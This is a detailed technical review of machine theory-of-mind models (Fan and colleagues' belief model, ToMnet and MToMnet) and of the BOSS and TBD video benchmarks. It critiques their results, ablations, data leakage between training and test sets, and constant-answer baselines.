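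In the procedure Fan and colleagues list, the beam search chooses the events without using the belief terms, although they describe the inference of events and beliefs as joint. If the model labels joint attention as no communication, evidence about beliefs cannot correct the error, and the model will probably miss any change in the common mind.

The model also has a short memory, as it predicts each belief change using only earlier changes from the current event. In the teddy bear scene, the owner's return probably starts a new event, so the belief terms no longer include the moment when he put the bear on the desk. The model would have to recognise "disappear" mainly from seeing a man search an empty desk. This seems a serious weakness for tracking false beliefs, which depend on what someone saw earlier.

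### How well does it predict belief changes?

Fan and colleagues used macro F1 to compare the model with random guessing and four neural networks. The simplest network took only the images as input and averaged 0.186. The strongest also used the image patch the person was looking at and a memory of its own earlier predictions. The table lists this network, the full model, and three versions of the model with a component removed or replaced.

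| System | m1 | m2 | m12 | m21 | mc | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Best neural network | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.155 | 0.244 |
| Model with the initial segments as events | 0.346 | 0.366 | 0.302 | 0.314 | 0.274 | 0.320 |
| Model with event labels chosen from the event prior alone | 0.365 | 0.364 | 0.305 | 0.324 | 0.273 | 0.326 |
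| Model with random event labels | 0.363 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Full model | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.351 | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.375 |

The full model averages 0.375, well above the best network's 0.244, but that network is a weak baseline, since answering "null" every time would score about 0.25. The full model does best on people's own beliefs and worst on the common mind, where it scores only slightly higher than always answering "null". Bortoletto and colleagues later averaged 0.488 with a neural network, but their published code assigns short clips at random to training and testing, so clips from the same video can end up in both.

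The component tests only partly support the idea behind the model. With random event labels, the model still averages 0.328, which preserves nearly two-thirds of its lead over the best network. Recognising the right event adds the remaining 0.047. Something else in the design must account for most of the lead, perhaps the rules about which belief changes can follow each other, but no experiment tested the model without those rules, or without gaze or pose.

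The model's lead does not seem to come from better features alone. One of the four networks received the same features, plus a memory of its earlier predictions, and still averaged only 0.242. Fan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in interpreting events, not in low-level perception. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the networks learned only from belief labels, while the model also learned from labels for communication events.

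The supplement by Fan and colleagues reports how well the model detects belief changes, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For "update", the areas range from 0.82 to 0.99 across the five minds. For "occur", they range from 0.42 to 0.67, so the model is poor at recognising when someone first becomes aware of an object, and for one person it is worse than guessing.

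### The video-summary study

Fan and colleagues also tested whether belief changes help to summarise a video in a few still frames. They scored each frame by adding the model's predicted probabilities of "occur" and "disappear", which they took to be the most important changes in what people believe. They used the highest-scoring frames as the summary and compared this method with three existing ones, which rely mainly on appearance and motion.

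Thirty-three non-experts who were unfamiliar with the videos each watched a whole video, saw the frames chosen by the different methods, and picked the set that best described the video. The order of the methods varied to avoid position bias. The raters significantly preferred the belief model's summaries. For the teddy bear video, the belief model's frames covered nearly all the important moments and were closer to the frames people had chosen than any other method's were. The other methods tended to pick clusters of similar frames.

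The study is good evidence that the model selects frames that help viewers follow a story. It is much weaker evidence that the model gets beliefs right, because nobody asked the raters what the people in the videos believed. The frames may also have done better simply because they were more spread out, and the study didn't compare them with frames taken at regular intervals.

The choice of score further weakens the link to beliefs, because it leaves out "update", the change the model detects best, and relies partly on "occur", the change it detects worst. People often become aware of an object when it comes into view and lose track of it when it vanishes, so a program that detected only those visible events might pick many of the same frames. Comparing that program's summaries with the model's would show whether modelling people's minds improves them.

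## How does a neural network learn to predict two people's beliefs at once?

Fan and colleagues designed much of their model by hand, including its features, its three kinds of event and its penalties for implausible belief changes. The alternative is to train a neural network on many examples of behaviour so that it learns what to track. Bortoletto and colleagues did this with MToMnet, which has a separate sub-network for each person on camera. Its name echoes that of ToMnet, an earlier network that processed the behaviour of one simulated agent at a time.

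### ToMnet and its simulated agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) began the research on machines that learn theory of mind from data. Earlier programs mostly relied on a hand-written assumption that agents choose nearly the best actions for their goals, and used it to infer goals and beliefs from actions. The paper's neural network, ToMnet, has no such assumption built in. It is given an agent's behavior in a few past episodes and predicts what the same agent will do in a new one. Because it is repeatedly given unfamiliar agents, it has to learn how to predict an agent's behavior from little evidence, which is a kind of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

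ToMnet has three parts, trained together:

- **The character network** turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total summarises the agent's lasting traits, such as which object it prefers.
- **The mental-state network** combines this summary with what the agent has done so far in the current episode. Its output summarises the agent's present state.
- **The prediction network** takes both summaries and the current layout of the maze. It predicts the agent's next step, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

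The agents moved around 11-by-11 mazes containing coloured objects. In one experiment, each agent had a favourite object, and a fifth of the agents also received a large penalty for every step. After seeing an agent make a long detour to an object, ToMnet confidently predicted that it would seek the same object again. ToMnet predicted this less confidently after seeing an agent take the nearest object, since the agent might only have been saving steps.

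In a harder experiment, the agents were neural networks. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 new ones. It learned to distinguish the three types without being given their types. Its summaries also revealed a difference that the researchers had not noticed among the agents without memory: some explored by following the wall on their right, and others the wall on their left.

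### ToMnet's false-belief test

For this test, agents had to reach a marked square before taking their favourite object. On 10% of arrivals, the four objects instantly swapped places. An agent could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares centred on it, so it could not see a swap more than two squares away.

Rabinowitz and colleagues made an agent pass its favourite object on the way to the marked square, then sometimes moved the object. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if the move happened within its view, but a move outside its view made no difference. The visible move is a true-belief control, like the one in which Sally watches Anne move the toy.

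ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including every swap, but it predicted a large change of course after swaps the agent could see and little change after swaps the agent could not. An observer that treated its own information as the agent's would predict a change in both cases. ToMnet somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps and did not learn a sharp boundary at two squares. The pattern was similar when its training included no swaps, so it had not simply memorised how agents behave after a swap.

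The simpler rule that distant changes seldom affect an agent's next step could produce a similar result, but it does not explain a further experiment in which the agents had different fields of view. ToMnet had to infer from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see, and its predictions reflected these differences. Rabinowitz and colleagues think that observing competent agents with limited views is enough for a network to learn that agents act on their own picture of the world, and they do not credit the three-part design for this success.

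Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict beliefs directly. To obtain labels, they gave the agents an extra output that estimated each object's location. ToMnet learned to predict these estimates, including mistaken ones, from the agents' movements. The researchers doubted that the method would scale, because it requires access to other minds during training and because nobody can predict another person's beliefs about everything. BOSS partly solves the first problem by having people name what they have in mind. BOSS and TBD avoid the second by covering only a few objects.

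### MToMnet from video to label

MToMnet works with recordings of real people and predicts labels for both of them. It has no equivalent of the character network, because it sees only the current clip and not a person's past behaviour. In the version without any exchange between the two people's networks, the data go through five steps:

1. **Encode the scene.** An encoder is a set of layers that turns raw input into a short list of numbers, called features. For the video frames, MToMnet uses a small convolutional network, which slides filters across the picture to detect visual patterns. Another encoder handles the bounding boxes, and a third handles the object-context matrix in BOSS. The two people share these encoders because they are in the same scene.
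2. **Encode each person.** Each person has a sub-network called a MindNet, with its own encoders for gaze and pose. The pose encoder is a graph convolutional network, which combines each joint's position with those of the joints connected to it, such as a wrist with an elbow. For TBD, a MindNet also receives video from the glasses.
3. **Join the features.** Each MindNet joins its person's features to those of the scene and rescales them to a similar range.
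4. **Follow them over time.** The features go through an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. It has a cell state, c, which is a running memory that it partly overwrites at each step, and a hidden state, h, which is what it outputs from that memory.
5. **Choose a label.** A fully connected layer, in which every input can affect every output, gives each possible label a score. The network converts the scores into probabilities and chooses the most probable label.

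As a formula, with x standing for the joined features and LN for the rescaling, the last three steps are:

P(label | x) ∝ exp(FC(LSTM(LN(x))))

FC is the fully connected layer, and ∝ means that the network scales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters to give the correct labels higher probabilities.

For BOSS, each MindNet predicts one of the 27 object labels. For TBD, the first MindNet has two classifiers, one for what the first person believes (m1) and one for what that person thinks the other believes (m12). The second MindNet has the same two classifiers for the second person (m2 and m21). A fifth classifier uses the product of the two networks' outputs to predict changes in the common mind.

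The LSTM is bidirectional, so it reads the sequence forwards and backwards. When it labels a frame in which the chooser is standing still, it can use the later frames in which he reaches for the marker. This is reasonable for analysing recordings, but a robot working with someone doesn't have the later frames yet.

For TBD, the sequences are only five frames long. At the dataset's rate of about 25 frames a second, five consecutive frames last about a fifth of a second, which is too short to show the woman in the apple scene both losing track of her partner and later moving the apple. MToMnet can still recognise that an object has just moved in front of someone, but it cannot infer a false belief from what that person saw or missed earlier in the video.

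Each MindNet processes everyone who takes a given position in the data, so what it learns is common to many people, unlike ToMnet's summary of one particular agent. Bortoletto and colleagues nevertheless suggest that separate MindNets can encode individual traits.

### Three ways to connect the two networks

If the two networks exchange no information, the chooser's MindNet receives the scene and the chooser's own gaze and pose, but not the measurements of his partner's gestures. Bortoletto and colleagues tried three ways of letting each network influence the other. The table gives the formulas for the first person, and swapping the numbers 1 and 2 gives those for the second.

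| Variant | What the networks exchange | Formula for the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-based | Their probabilities for each label | argmax P(label given x1)^τ × P(label given x2) |
| Implicit communication | Their cell states | z1 = FC(h1) ⋆ c2 |
| Common ground | One vector made from both cell states | cg = FC(c1 ∥ c2), then z1 = FC(h1) ⋆ cg |

The symbol ∥ means joining two lists end to end. In the last two variants, the classifier uses z1 instead of h1, and the fully connected layer resizes the list so that the two parts can be combined. The star stands for one of four operations: adding the numbers, multiplying them, joining the lists, or cross-attention, in which the network calculates how much weight to give each part of the other input.

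Despite its name, the common-ground vector can include anything from either network's memory. If only the hider knows that the teddy bear is in the bag, the vector can still include that information, whereas TBD's common mind would exclude it.

### Re-ranking with three objects

For each person, the decision-based rule raises the probability from that person's own network to the power τ (tau), then multiplies it by the probability from the other person's network. Bortoletto and colleagues set τ to 2. Suppose the demonstrator wants the marker, but the chooser has misread her gesture and has the scissors in mind. The first two rows below give made-up probabilities from the two networks, each of which is right about its own person. The last two rows give the scores after re-ranking.

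| | Marker | Scissors | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's network | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chooser's network | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Demonstrator's new score | 0.70² × 0.40 = 0.196 | 0.20² × 0.50 = 0.020 | 0.10² × 0.10 = 0.001 |
| Chooser's new score | 0.40² × 0.70 = 0.112 | 0.50² × 0.20 = 0.050 | 0.10² × 0.10 = 0.001 |

The prediction for the demonstrator is still the marker, but the prediction for the chooser changes from the scissors to the marker, which is wrong. The chooser's prediction would have stayed correct only if the chooser's network had assigned the scissors at least 1.87 times the probability of the marker (the square root of 0.70 ÷ 0.20), and it assigned them only 1.25 times.

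The same calculation would correct a mistake if the chooser did have the marker in mind. The rule helps when the two people agree, but it can make the predictions worse when they don't. A larger τ weakens the pull. If τ were 1, both people would get the same scores, so their predictions could never differ.

There are two questions here, one about each person, whereas multiplying probabilities makes sense when two sources give independent evidence about a single question. Bortoletto and colleagues adapted the rule from language games in which a speaker picks words by estimating how a listener will interpret them. The speaker has a good reason to favour words the listener will understand, but nothing similar makes a confused chooser's belief match his partner's intention. Telling the two people apart matters most in the frames where the chooser is mistaken.

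### Results on BOSS and TBD

The table compares the main versions with the best earlier result on each dataset. For BOSS, that is the result from the retrained LSTM baseline, and for TBD, it is the figure Fan and colleagues reported for their model.

| System | BOSS accuracy | TBD average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 0.611 | 0.375 |
| MToMnet without exchange | 0.653 | 0.420 |
| Decision-based | 0.659 | 0.405 |
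| Best implicit-communication version | 0.713 | 0.488 |
| Common ground, joining the lists | 0.729 | 0.488 |

On BOSS, the best version beats the retrained baseline by 0.118. The network gains about a third of this lead (0.042) without any exchange, and the common-ground vector adds the other 0.076. The benefit of common ground depends heavily on how the network combines the vectors. It scores 0.729 when the network joins them, 0.607 when it adds them, and 0.299 when it uses cross-attention. The last two scores are worse than with no exchange. Bortoletto and colleagues tried eight versions with an exchange of vectors, so picking the best one probably overstates its advantage a little.

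A larger network does not explain the gain. The common-ground version has 460,886 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 8,500 more than the version without exchange, and implicit communication usually adds only 256. The retrained BOSS baselines have 21 to 24 million. MToMnet also trained in less than three hours, compared with 17 to 20 for those baselines. On TBD, MToMnet's size advantage is less clear. The strongest earlier neural network had about 164,000 trainable parameters to MToMnet's 474,000, but it also used a large image-recognition network whose parameters were mostly fixed.

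The TBD scores of 0.488 and 0.375 can't be compared reliably because they come from different tests. Fan and colleagues held out whole videos, whereas the University of Stuttgart code for MToMnet splits short clips at random. The mix of labels is also very different. In Fan and colleagues' test, nearly all the labels for people's own beliefs were "null". By Bortoletto and colleagues' counts, "update" is the correct label for the first person's belief in 54% of their test clips. Random guessing scores 0.10 in the older test, but would score about 0.16 to 0.18 in the newer one on the four minds for which there are counts.

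MToMnet still does much better than guessing, and better than always giving the most common label, which would score no more than about 0.26 on any of those four minds. But these figures don't show how far it would beat the older model on the same videos. The split also depends on the random seed, a number that sets the order of the shuffle. According to the University of Stuttgart's documentation, testing with a different seed from the one used in training will probably leak training data into the test.

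The comparison with MToMnet's own version without exchange is more informative, because both versions use the same pool of clips.

| Version | m1 | m2 | m12 | m21 | mc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without exchange | 0.276 | 0.473 | 0.313 | 0.473 | 0.566 |
| Decision-based | 0.442 | 0.313 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.459 |
| Common ground, joining the lists | 0.477 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.583 |

Almost all of the improvement from common ground is in m1 and m12, the two outputs of the first MindNet. The second MindNet's scores fall slightly. Re-ranking also raises the first MindNet's scores, but it lowers the second's by nearly as much, and the average drops because the score for the common mind falls too.

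In their discussion, Bortoletto and colleagues say that "explicit" theory of mind improves on the version without exchange by 19% on BOSS and by up to 60% on TBD. Calculated from their own scores, the gains are 12% on BOSS and 16% in the TBD average. The 19% matches the lead over the retrained BOSS baseline, but that lead includes improvements unrelated to the exchange.

### Is the exchange a theory of mind?

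Bortoletto and colleagues call the exchange explicit modelling of theory of mind because the network has a separate part for each person and a channel that lets one part affect predictions about the other person. People also interpret one person's behaviour in light of another's. Adding the channel improves the best versions of the network.

However, the exchange could improve the prediction simply by providing more information about the scene, even if neither network represented anything as a belief. The demonstrator's circling finger is among the best clues to what the chooser has in mind. Without the exchange, the chooser's MindNet can get this clue only from the video frames; the exchange adds features derived from the demonstrator's measured pose and gaze.

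Two results favour this explanation. The decision-based variant, the only one that exchanges predictions about beliefs, gains just 0.006 on BOSS and does worse on TBD, while the variants that exchange general-purpose memory do much better. Also, only m12 improves, whereas both m12 and m21 should improve if the exchange helped the model reason about what one person thinks of another's mind. The first MindNet seems to have lacked information that the second one had, possibly because only one person in each TBD pair wore an eye tracker.

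However, Bortoletto and colleagues also tested a single MindNet on BOSS, and its accuracy was only about 0.61. If it received both people's gaze and pose, then combining the information in one network was not enough, and keeping the people separate helped. But the paper does not describe the single MindNet's inputs, and one MindNet is presumably a much smaller network than two. A clearer experiment would keep both MindNets, give each of them both people's gaze and pose from the start, and remove the exchange. If accuracy stayed near 0.73, that would show that the exchange had been a way of sharing features.

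As further evidence, Bortoletto and colleagues compared the two MindNets' hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. They plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In their examples, the states of the two networks form separate groups. They interpret this as a sign that each MindNet represents its own person's cues and combines them with the scene in its own way.

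The separation in the plot is weak evidence that the two networks learned different information. They start from different random parameters and train separately, so the same position in their hidden states can represent different things. Two networks that had learned the same information could therefore still form separate groups, and so might two untrained ones. The same separation also appears in all the variants, including those that score badly. More informative tests would be to check whether one person's belief can be predicted from the other person's hidden state, or to change what one person sees and check whether only that person's predicted belief changes.

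ToMnet passed a test on matched pairs of scenes, in which Rabinowitz and colleagues moved an object in or out of an agent's view and kept everything else the same. MToMnet has no comparable result. It scores higher on TBD's false beliefs with the exchange than without it, but those examples come from ordinary clips with uneven labels, not from matched pairs.

### Later work

There appear to be no results from 2025 or 2026 on either BOSS or TBD, so MToMnet's scores seem to be the latest as well as the highest. Newer work cites the datasets but tests models on other material. *Mind the Motions* (2025), for example, cites BOSS, TBD and MToMnet but introduces its own benchmark of everyday body language.

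*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) presents a model that treats beliefs as hidden variables and learns them from the actions they help to predict, so it could in principle do without belief labels. On written theory-of-mind tests, it often predicted actions as well as or better than other methods, and its belief predictions were often among the best even though several competitors had learned from labels or received feedback. But those tests involve a single step and only a few possible beliefs. In a BOSS recording, a model would have to follow a chooser through several guesses, and during some of them he may do nothing that reveals what he has in mind.

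## Do high scores on BOSS and TBD depend on reading people?

MToMnet's best version gets about 73% of the labels right on BOSS. Its inputs include measurements of each person's gaze and pose, but the score did not fall when Bortoletto and colleagues removed those measurements. The score is therefore not good evidence that the network succeeds by watching people closely.

### BOSS without gaze or pose

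Both teams that trained models on BOSS ran ablations, testing their models with different inputs. Duan and colleagues tested four baseline networks in 2022, and Bortoletto and colleagues tested the best version of MToMnet in 2024. The 2022 figures below are averages of the four networks' published scores. The last column shows MToMnet's scores before Bortoletto and colleagues replaced the inaccurate object boxes.

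| Inputs | 2022 networks, average | MToMnet | MToMnet, original boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 15.1% | 48.0% | |
| Video and gaze | 13.0% | 46.2% | |
| Video and pose | 13.7% | 45.5% | |
| Video, gaze and pose | 13.4% | 47.8% | |
| Video and object-context matrix | 11.6% | 45.7% | |
| Video and boxes | 20.3% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Video, boxes and matrix | 21.0% | 73.6% | 53.5% |
| Everything | 19.2% | 72.9% | 53.9% |

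Object boxes are the only single addition that clearly helps. They raise MToMnet's score from 48.0% to 73.6%. Adding gaze, pose and the matrix as well gives 72.9%, a drop too small to show that the extra inputs do harm. In the 2022 networks, gaze and pose lowered the average slightly. Those results alone would be weak evidence because Duan and colleagues trained the networks only briefly, but MToMnet shows the same pattern after far more training.

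The people are still visible in the video, so MToMnet may learn something from how their arms move. The boxes might help by showing what an arm is reaching for. Gaze is harder to recover from the frames. Duan and colleagues shrank each frame to 128 by 128 pixels, and at that size a blurred face probably covers only a few pixels.

On BOSS, the benefit of the exchange between MToMnet's two MindNets probably does not come from passing one person's measured gaze and pose to the other person's network. When the ablation removes gaze and pose, both networks receive exactly the same input, though they can still give different answers because each is trained on the labels for a different person. This version keeps the exchange and scores 73.6%, whereas the version with every input but no exchange scores 65.3%.

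### Could poor data explain it?

Bortoletto and colleagues blame the quality of the data. They corrected the boxes but couldn't correct the gaze estimates because the faces were blurred. Gaze might help if it were measured better.

The history of the boxes supports them. The original boxes added only 5 points to the score from video alone, and anyone judging by that result would have thought the positions of objects barely mattered. The new ones added more than 25. With every input included, the correction raised the score by 19 points, two and a half times the gain from the exchange between the MindNets. Gaze could be in the position the boxes were in before someone corrected them. (The paper credits the new boxes to the object detector YOLOv5, but the documentation for University of Stuttgart's *BOSS* code credits YOLOv8.)

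The models also did not receive some of the best evidence about people. Both teams used only the 300 videos filmed from the side of the room and left out the recordings from the hand sensors. Participants in BOSS communicate largely with their hands, but the pose data have only 25 points per person. That is too few to follow the fingers, so a model might not be able to distinguish miming a circle from miming a cut.

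However, blurred faces are a poor explanation for why pose did not help either, because a program can find shoulders, elbows and wrists without seeing a face. The data may still be too coarse, but if so, the problem affects pose as well as gaze.

If Bortoletto and colleagues are right about the data, better recordings might make it possible to do well on BOSS by reading people. Even so, MToMnet reached 73% without needing the gaze and pose measurements, so that score is no evidence that it can use them. To test whether the released videos preserve those cues, researchers could ask people to watch them and name what each participant has in mind. If people did no better when they could see the participants than when they could see only the objects, the problem would be in the recordings.

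### What the objects give away

Duan and colleagues say the boxes help because knowing which objects are in the frame greatly reduces the number of possible answers. For every frame, a model receives a list with one row for each of the 27 objects, in the same order as the 27 labels. Each row contains the corners of the object's box, or four zeros if the object is absent. A network can therefore easily learn that an object with a row of zeros is a poor answer, without learning what any object looks like.

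The boxes also show what people do. When the chooser picks up the marker, its box moves off the table, and at that moment he almost certainly has the marker in mind. Naming the object in someone's hand is useful but takes hardly any theory of mind. Frames are harder when he is still deciding and every tool is in its place.

The contextual object narrows the answer further because, according to *BOSS*, each one goes with only two or three of the 11 tools. The table compares guessing from the context alone with the published results. The guessing figures are calculations that assume people think only of objects that fit the context.

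| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess among all 27 labels | 3.7% |
| Best network of 2022 | 24.2% |
| Guess among the contextual object and its two or three tools | 25% to 33% |
| Guess among the two or three tools, when the person has a tool in mind | 33% to 50% |
| MToMnet, video only | 48.0% |
| MToMnet, video and boxes | 73.6% |

A guesser that knew only the context could thus score about 7 to 13 times the random baseline of 3.7%. That would match or beat the best network of 2022, whose score looked impressive next to that baseline. This estimate may be too high, because a confused chooser may think of a tool that does not fit. It may also be too low, because it treats all the fitting tools as equally likely. If four out of five people think of the marker when they see the magazine, always answering "marker" will be right far more than half the time.

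This kind of guessing does not fully account for the 73.6% score. To reach it, a program would probably also need to use something else, such as how popular each tool is, when people usually switch from thinking about the magazine to thinking about the marker, or how a box moves when someone picks the object up. It might also need to read people. Nobody has reported how high a program could score with those three cues but without reading people, although the popularity baseline would be easy to compute from the counts in the object-context matrix.

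One of the 2022 networks, the one with a sliding filter, scored 9.24% both from video alone and with the matrix added. The identical scores suggest that it gave the same answer for every input in both cases. If so, a program that ignores its input can score at least 9%.

To test how much the contextual objects matter, Duan and colleagues covered them in the training videos, trained the four networks on the altered frames, and tested the networks on ordinary frames. Accuracy was lower by 4.8 points on average, and by 7.2 points for the network with the largest drop. Networks trained without visible contextual objects therefore still averaged about 10%. The comparison probably overstates the value of context, because uncovered objects appeared only in the test, and unfamiliar frames can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to context. Covering the objects in both the training and test videos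 would have avoided this problem.

### The same people and contexts in training and test

Knowing the context helps in the test only if the same contexts appeared in training, and in BOSS they did. Duan and colleagues randomly assigned 180 of the 300 videos to training, 60 to validation (choosing the best version of a model) and 60 to testing. Each of the 15 contexts has about 20 videos, and around 12 of those end up in the training set, so it is practically impossible for a test video to have an unfamiliar context.

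The same people also recur, with each of the ten pairs appearing in about 30 videos, 18 of them in the training set on average. If each pair went through each context twice, as seems likely from the numbers, about 60% of the test videos have a counterpart in the training set where the same two people deal with the same object. A network could learn that a particular pair settles on the scissors for the magazine and repeat that answer. MToMnet probably used the same split, because the released dataset comes already divided and the documentation for the *BOSS* code from Stuttgart describes the code as based on the original implementation.

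A test score earned under these conditions does not show whether a model could follow a new pair of people, or work out what someone wants done with an object the model has never seen in use. Using these regularities is not cheating, since they would also help a robot that always worked with the same ten pairs and 15 objects.

Such regularities are less useful when the chooser is mistaken. In 20 of the 60 test videos, he selected at least one wrong object before the right one. Duan and colleagues report separate results for these videos, but only for the briefly trained networks that received only video, and the results conflict. The LSTM network scored higher on them than on the other 40 videos (19.9% against 14.6%), but the GRU network scored much lower (11.1% against 20.3%). These scores also average over whole videos, including the frames after the chooser has corrected himself. No one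 has published scores for just the frames in which he is wrong.

### The same networks after more training

Duan and colleagues concluded from the low 2022 scores that BOSS was a challenging task. Bortoletto and colleagues trained the same four designs for 300 passes through the data instead of five, and the table shows how far the designs' scores rose.

| Network | 5 passes | 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
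| Each frame separately | 24.2% | 43.8% |
| Sliding filter over neighbouring frames | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| GRU memory | 15.2% | 52.7% |
| LSTM memory | 14.0% | 61.1% |

The network with an LSTM rose from 13.99% to 61.1%, and the network that had been worst became the best. The retraining results suggest that networks with memory take longer to train, which would be a simpler explanation for why networks without long-term memory did better in 2022. Duan and colleagues had suggested that tracking changes over long videos mainly added noise. Their experiments with different inputs stopped training at the same early point, so they show what a network picks up first but not what it could eventually use.

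Better boxes do not seem to have caused the rise, since Bortoletto and colleagues report that the baselines did not benefit from them. That makes it puzzling that they also say MToMnet beats the baselines even with the original boxes, since it then scores 53.9%, well below the retrained LSTM network's 61.1%.

Much of the apparent difficulty of BOSS in 2022 therefore came from stopping the training too early. But the higher scores do not show that inferring beliefs is easy. Each baseline has more than 21 million adjustable parameters and was trained on the same 180 videos 300 times, so it could have memorised what each pair did in each context. Researchers usually guard against memorisation by keeping the version of a network that does best on the validation set. Here the validation videos feature the same pairs and contexts as the training videos, so this safeguard would favour a network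 that had memorised them.

### How far "null" goes on TBD

In TBD, a model predicts changes of belief, so it cannot answer by naming a suitable object. The main shortcut is to answer "null", meaning that nothing has changed. The table uses Fan and colleagues' label counts for the whole dataset. The shares, the scores for always answering "null" and the leads are calculated from their published tables.

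| Mind | Share of "null" | Macro F1 of always "null" | 2021 model's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's belief (m1) | 99.06% | 0.249 | 0.182 |
| Second person's belief (m2) | 99.07% | 0.249 | 0.194 |
| First person's estimate of the other's belief (m12) | 99.66% | 0.250 | 0.101 |
| Second person's estimate of the other's belief (m21) | 99.58% | 0.249 | 0.100 |
| Common mind (mc) | 99.86% | 0.250 | 0.049 |

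Of the 712,068 labels, 708,119 (99.4%) are "null". For the first person's belief, always answering "null" gets an F1 of 0.995 on "null" and 0 on the other three labels, for an average of 0.249. These counts cover all 88 videos, not just the 26 in the test set, but the proportions in the test set cannot be very different. Fan and colleagues report that random guessing scores 0.103 on the same belief, about what these proportions would produce.

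The two simplest neural networks from 2021 score exactly 0.250 on the common mind, so they had probably learned to answer "null" there every time. The full model's average of 0.375 is higher than any constant answer could achieve, so it must be detecting some real changes. What it detects might still be simple. The two people have almost the same number of "update" labels (1,226 and 1,239), as one would expect if both usually notice when an object moves. A program that marked an update for everyone in the room whenever an object moved might do quite well, but nobody has reported its score.

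The input ablation on TBD gives slightly more support than the one on BOSS to the idea that high scores depend on reading people. MToMnet averages 0.488 with every input and 0.487 with only the room video and the gaze and pose measurements, so on TBD it does almost as well without boxes. The worst combination Bortoletto and colleagues tried, the room video plus the video from the glasses, gets 0.449. Gaze in TBD comes from a real eye tracker for at least one person, which fits the argument that better measurements help. But the scores span only 0.039, and the full network's average varies by about 0.022 between runs.

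### False beliefs that a constant answer gets right

Bortoletto and colleagues also scored their networks on the clips that annotators marked as containing false beliefs. Their table of label counts shows that nearly all the correct answers in these clips are "null", although the clips seem to offer the most direct test of theory of mind on either dataset.

| False beliefs in the test set | Cases | "Null" is correct | Always "null" | MToMnet without exchange | Best MToMnet version |
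|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 103 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Second-order | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Both together | 127 | 124 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A program that always answered "null" would beat every reported version of MToMnet. This result is also calculated from the published counts, which are consistent with the reported scores. The version that scores 0.78 on first-order cases scores 0.86 on second-order ones. Weighted by the 103 first-order and 24 second-order cases, these average 0.80, which matches the combined score that Bortoletto and colleagues report for it.

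This is because almost anyone who misses an event keeps the old belief, as the teddy bear's owner did, so the correct label is "null". Bortoletto and colleagues noticed that "null" dominated these cases and used this to explain why the second-order ones were easier, but they did not compare their networks with a baseline that always gives the same answer.

The false-belief score lacks a true-belief control. Always answering "null" would be correct in only 937 (36%) of the 2,619 first-order test cases that do not involve a false belief. A fair comparison would report each network's scores on both kinds of case, ideally using clips that differ only in whether the person saw the change.

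MToMnet still deserves some credit, because its best version does respond to something in the first-order false-belief clips. It is right on 78% of them, while a network that answered "null" at random in 36% of cases would be right on about 35%. A network that ignored the clip would tend to predict a change, since "update" was the most common training label for each person's own belief. MToMnet could be responding to the person being absent or looking elsewhere, which would be the right reason, or it could be recognising the scene from training. The training set contains 282 first-order false-belief cases, 276 of them labelled "null", and many probably come from the same recordings as the test cases because the split shuffles short clips.

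The exchange between the networks clearly helps on first-order cases, where the score rises from 0.49 to 0.78. This improvement of about 60% is the figure Bortoletto and colleagues quote for TBD. The 24 second-order cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Each one changes the score by about 4 percentage points, and some may be neighbouring clips of the same moment.

### Two tests with the same name

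The 2021 and 2024 TBD scores come from different splits and different mixes of labels, as the comparison of MToMnet with the older model showed. The published counts can be used to estimate how serious the overlap between training and test data is in the newer version.

MToMnet's training and test sets together contain 2,907 clips labeled "update" for the first person's belief, but the whole original dataset has only 1,226 such labels. Adding the validation clips, which the table omits, would bring the total to roughly 3,600, or about three clips per original label. The most likely explanation is that the clips overlap, so the same change appears in several of them. Shuffling would then spread these near copies across the training, validation and test sets. If each change appeared in three clips and 60% of all clips went into training, about 84% of the test clips showing a change would have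 at least one near copy in the training set.

The University of Stuttgart warning about random seeds concerns a different leak. If someone tested a model with a different seed from the one used in training, about 60% of the test clips would come from the training set. Keeping the same seed prevents this, but the shuffle still puts near copies from the same video in both the training and test sets. The three runs behind each published score used different seeds, so they probably used different test sets.

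It is also unclear how the score was calculated. Macro F1 averages over four labels, but in the published counts for the newer test set, "disappear" never occurs for either person's own belief. F1 for a label with no true cases is undefined unless a convention is adopted. If the missing label counts as 0, a perfect model scores only 0.75, and if it is left out, a perfect model scores 1. The MToMnet paper does not say which convention it uses. Always answering "update" for the first person would score 0.17 under the first convention and 0.23 under the second.

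Some software counts a label that never occurs in the test data only if the model predicts it at least once, so a single wrong prediction of "disappear" can cut the score by a quarter. This may be why, with the best common-ground version, the scores for m1 and m2 vary by about 0.07 between runs, compared with about 0.01 for m12 and m21, where all four labels occur. Other causes are possible, including the different test sets.

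MToMnet's best versions score between 0.45 and 0.49 on m12 and m21. A program that separated "update" from "null" perfectly but never recognised "occur" or "disappear" would score 0.50 on a four-label average. MToMnet's best versions may therefore be good at the two common labels and nearly useless on the rare ones, but checking this would require a separate score for each label.

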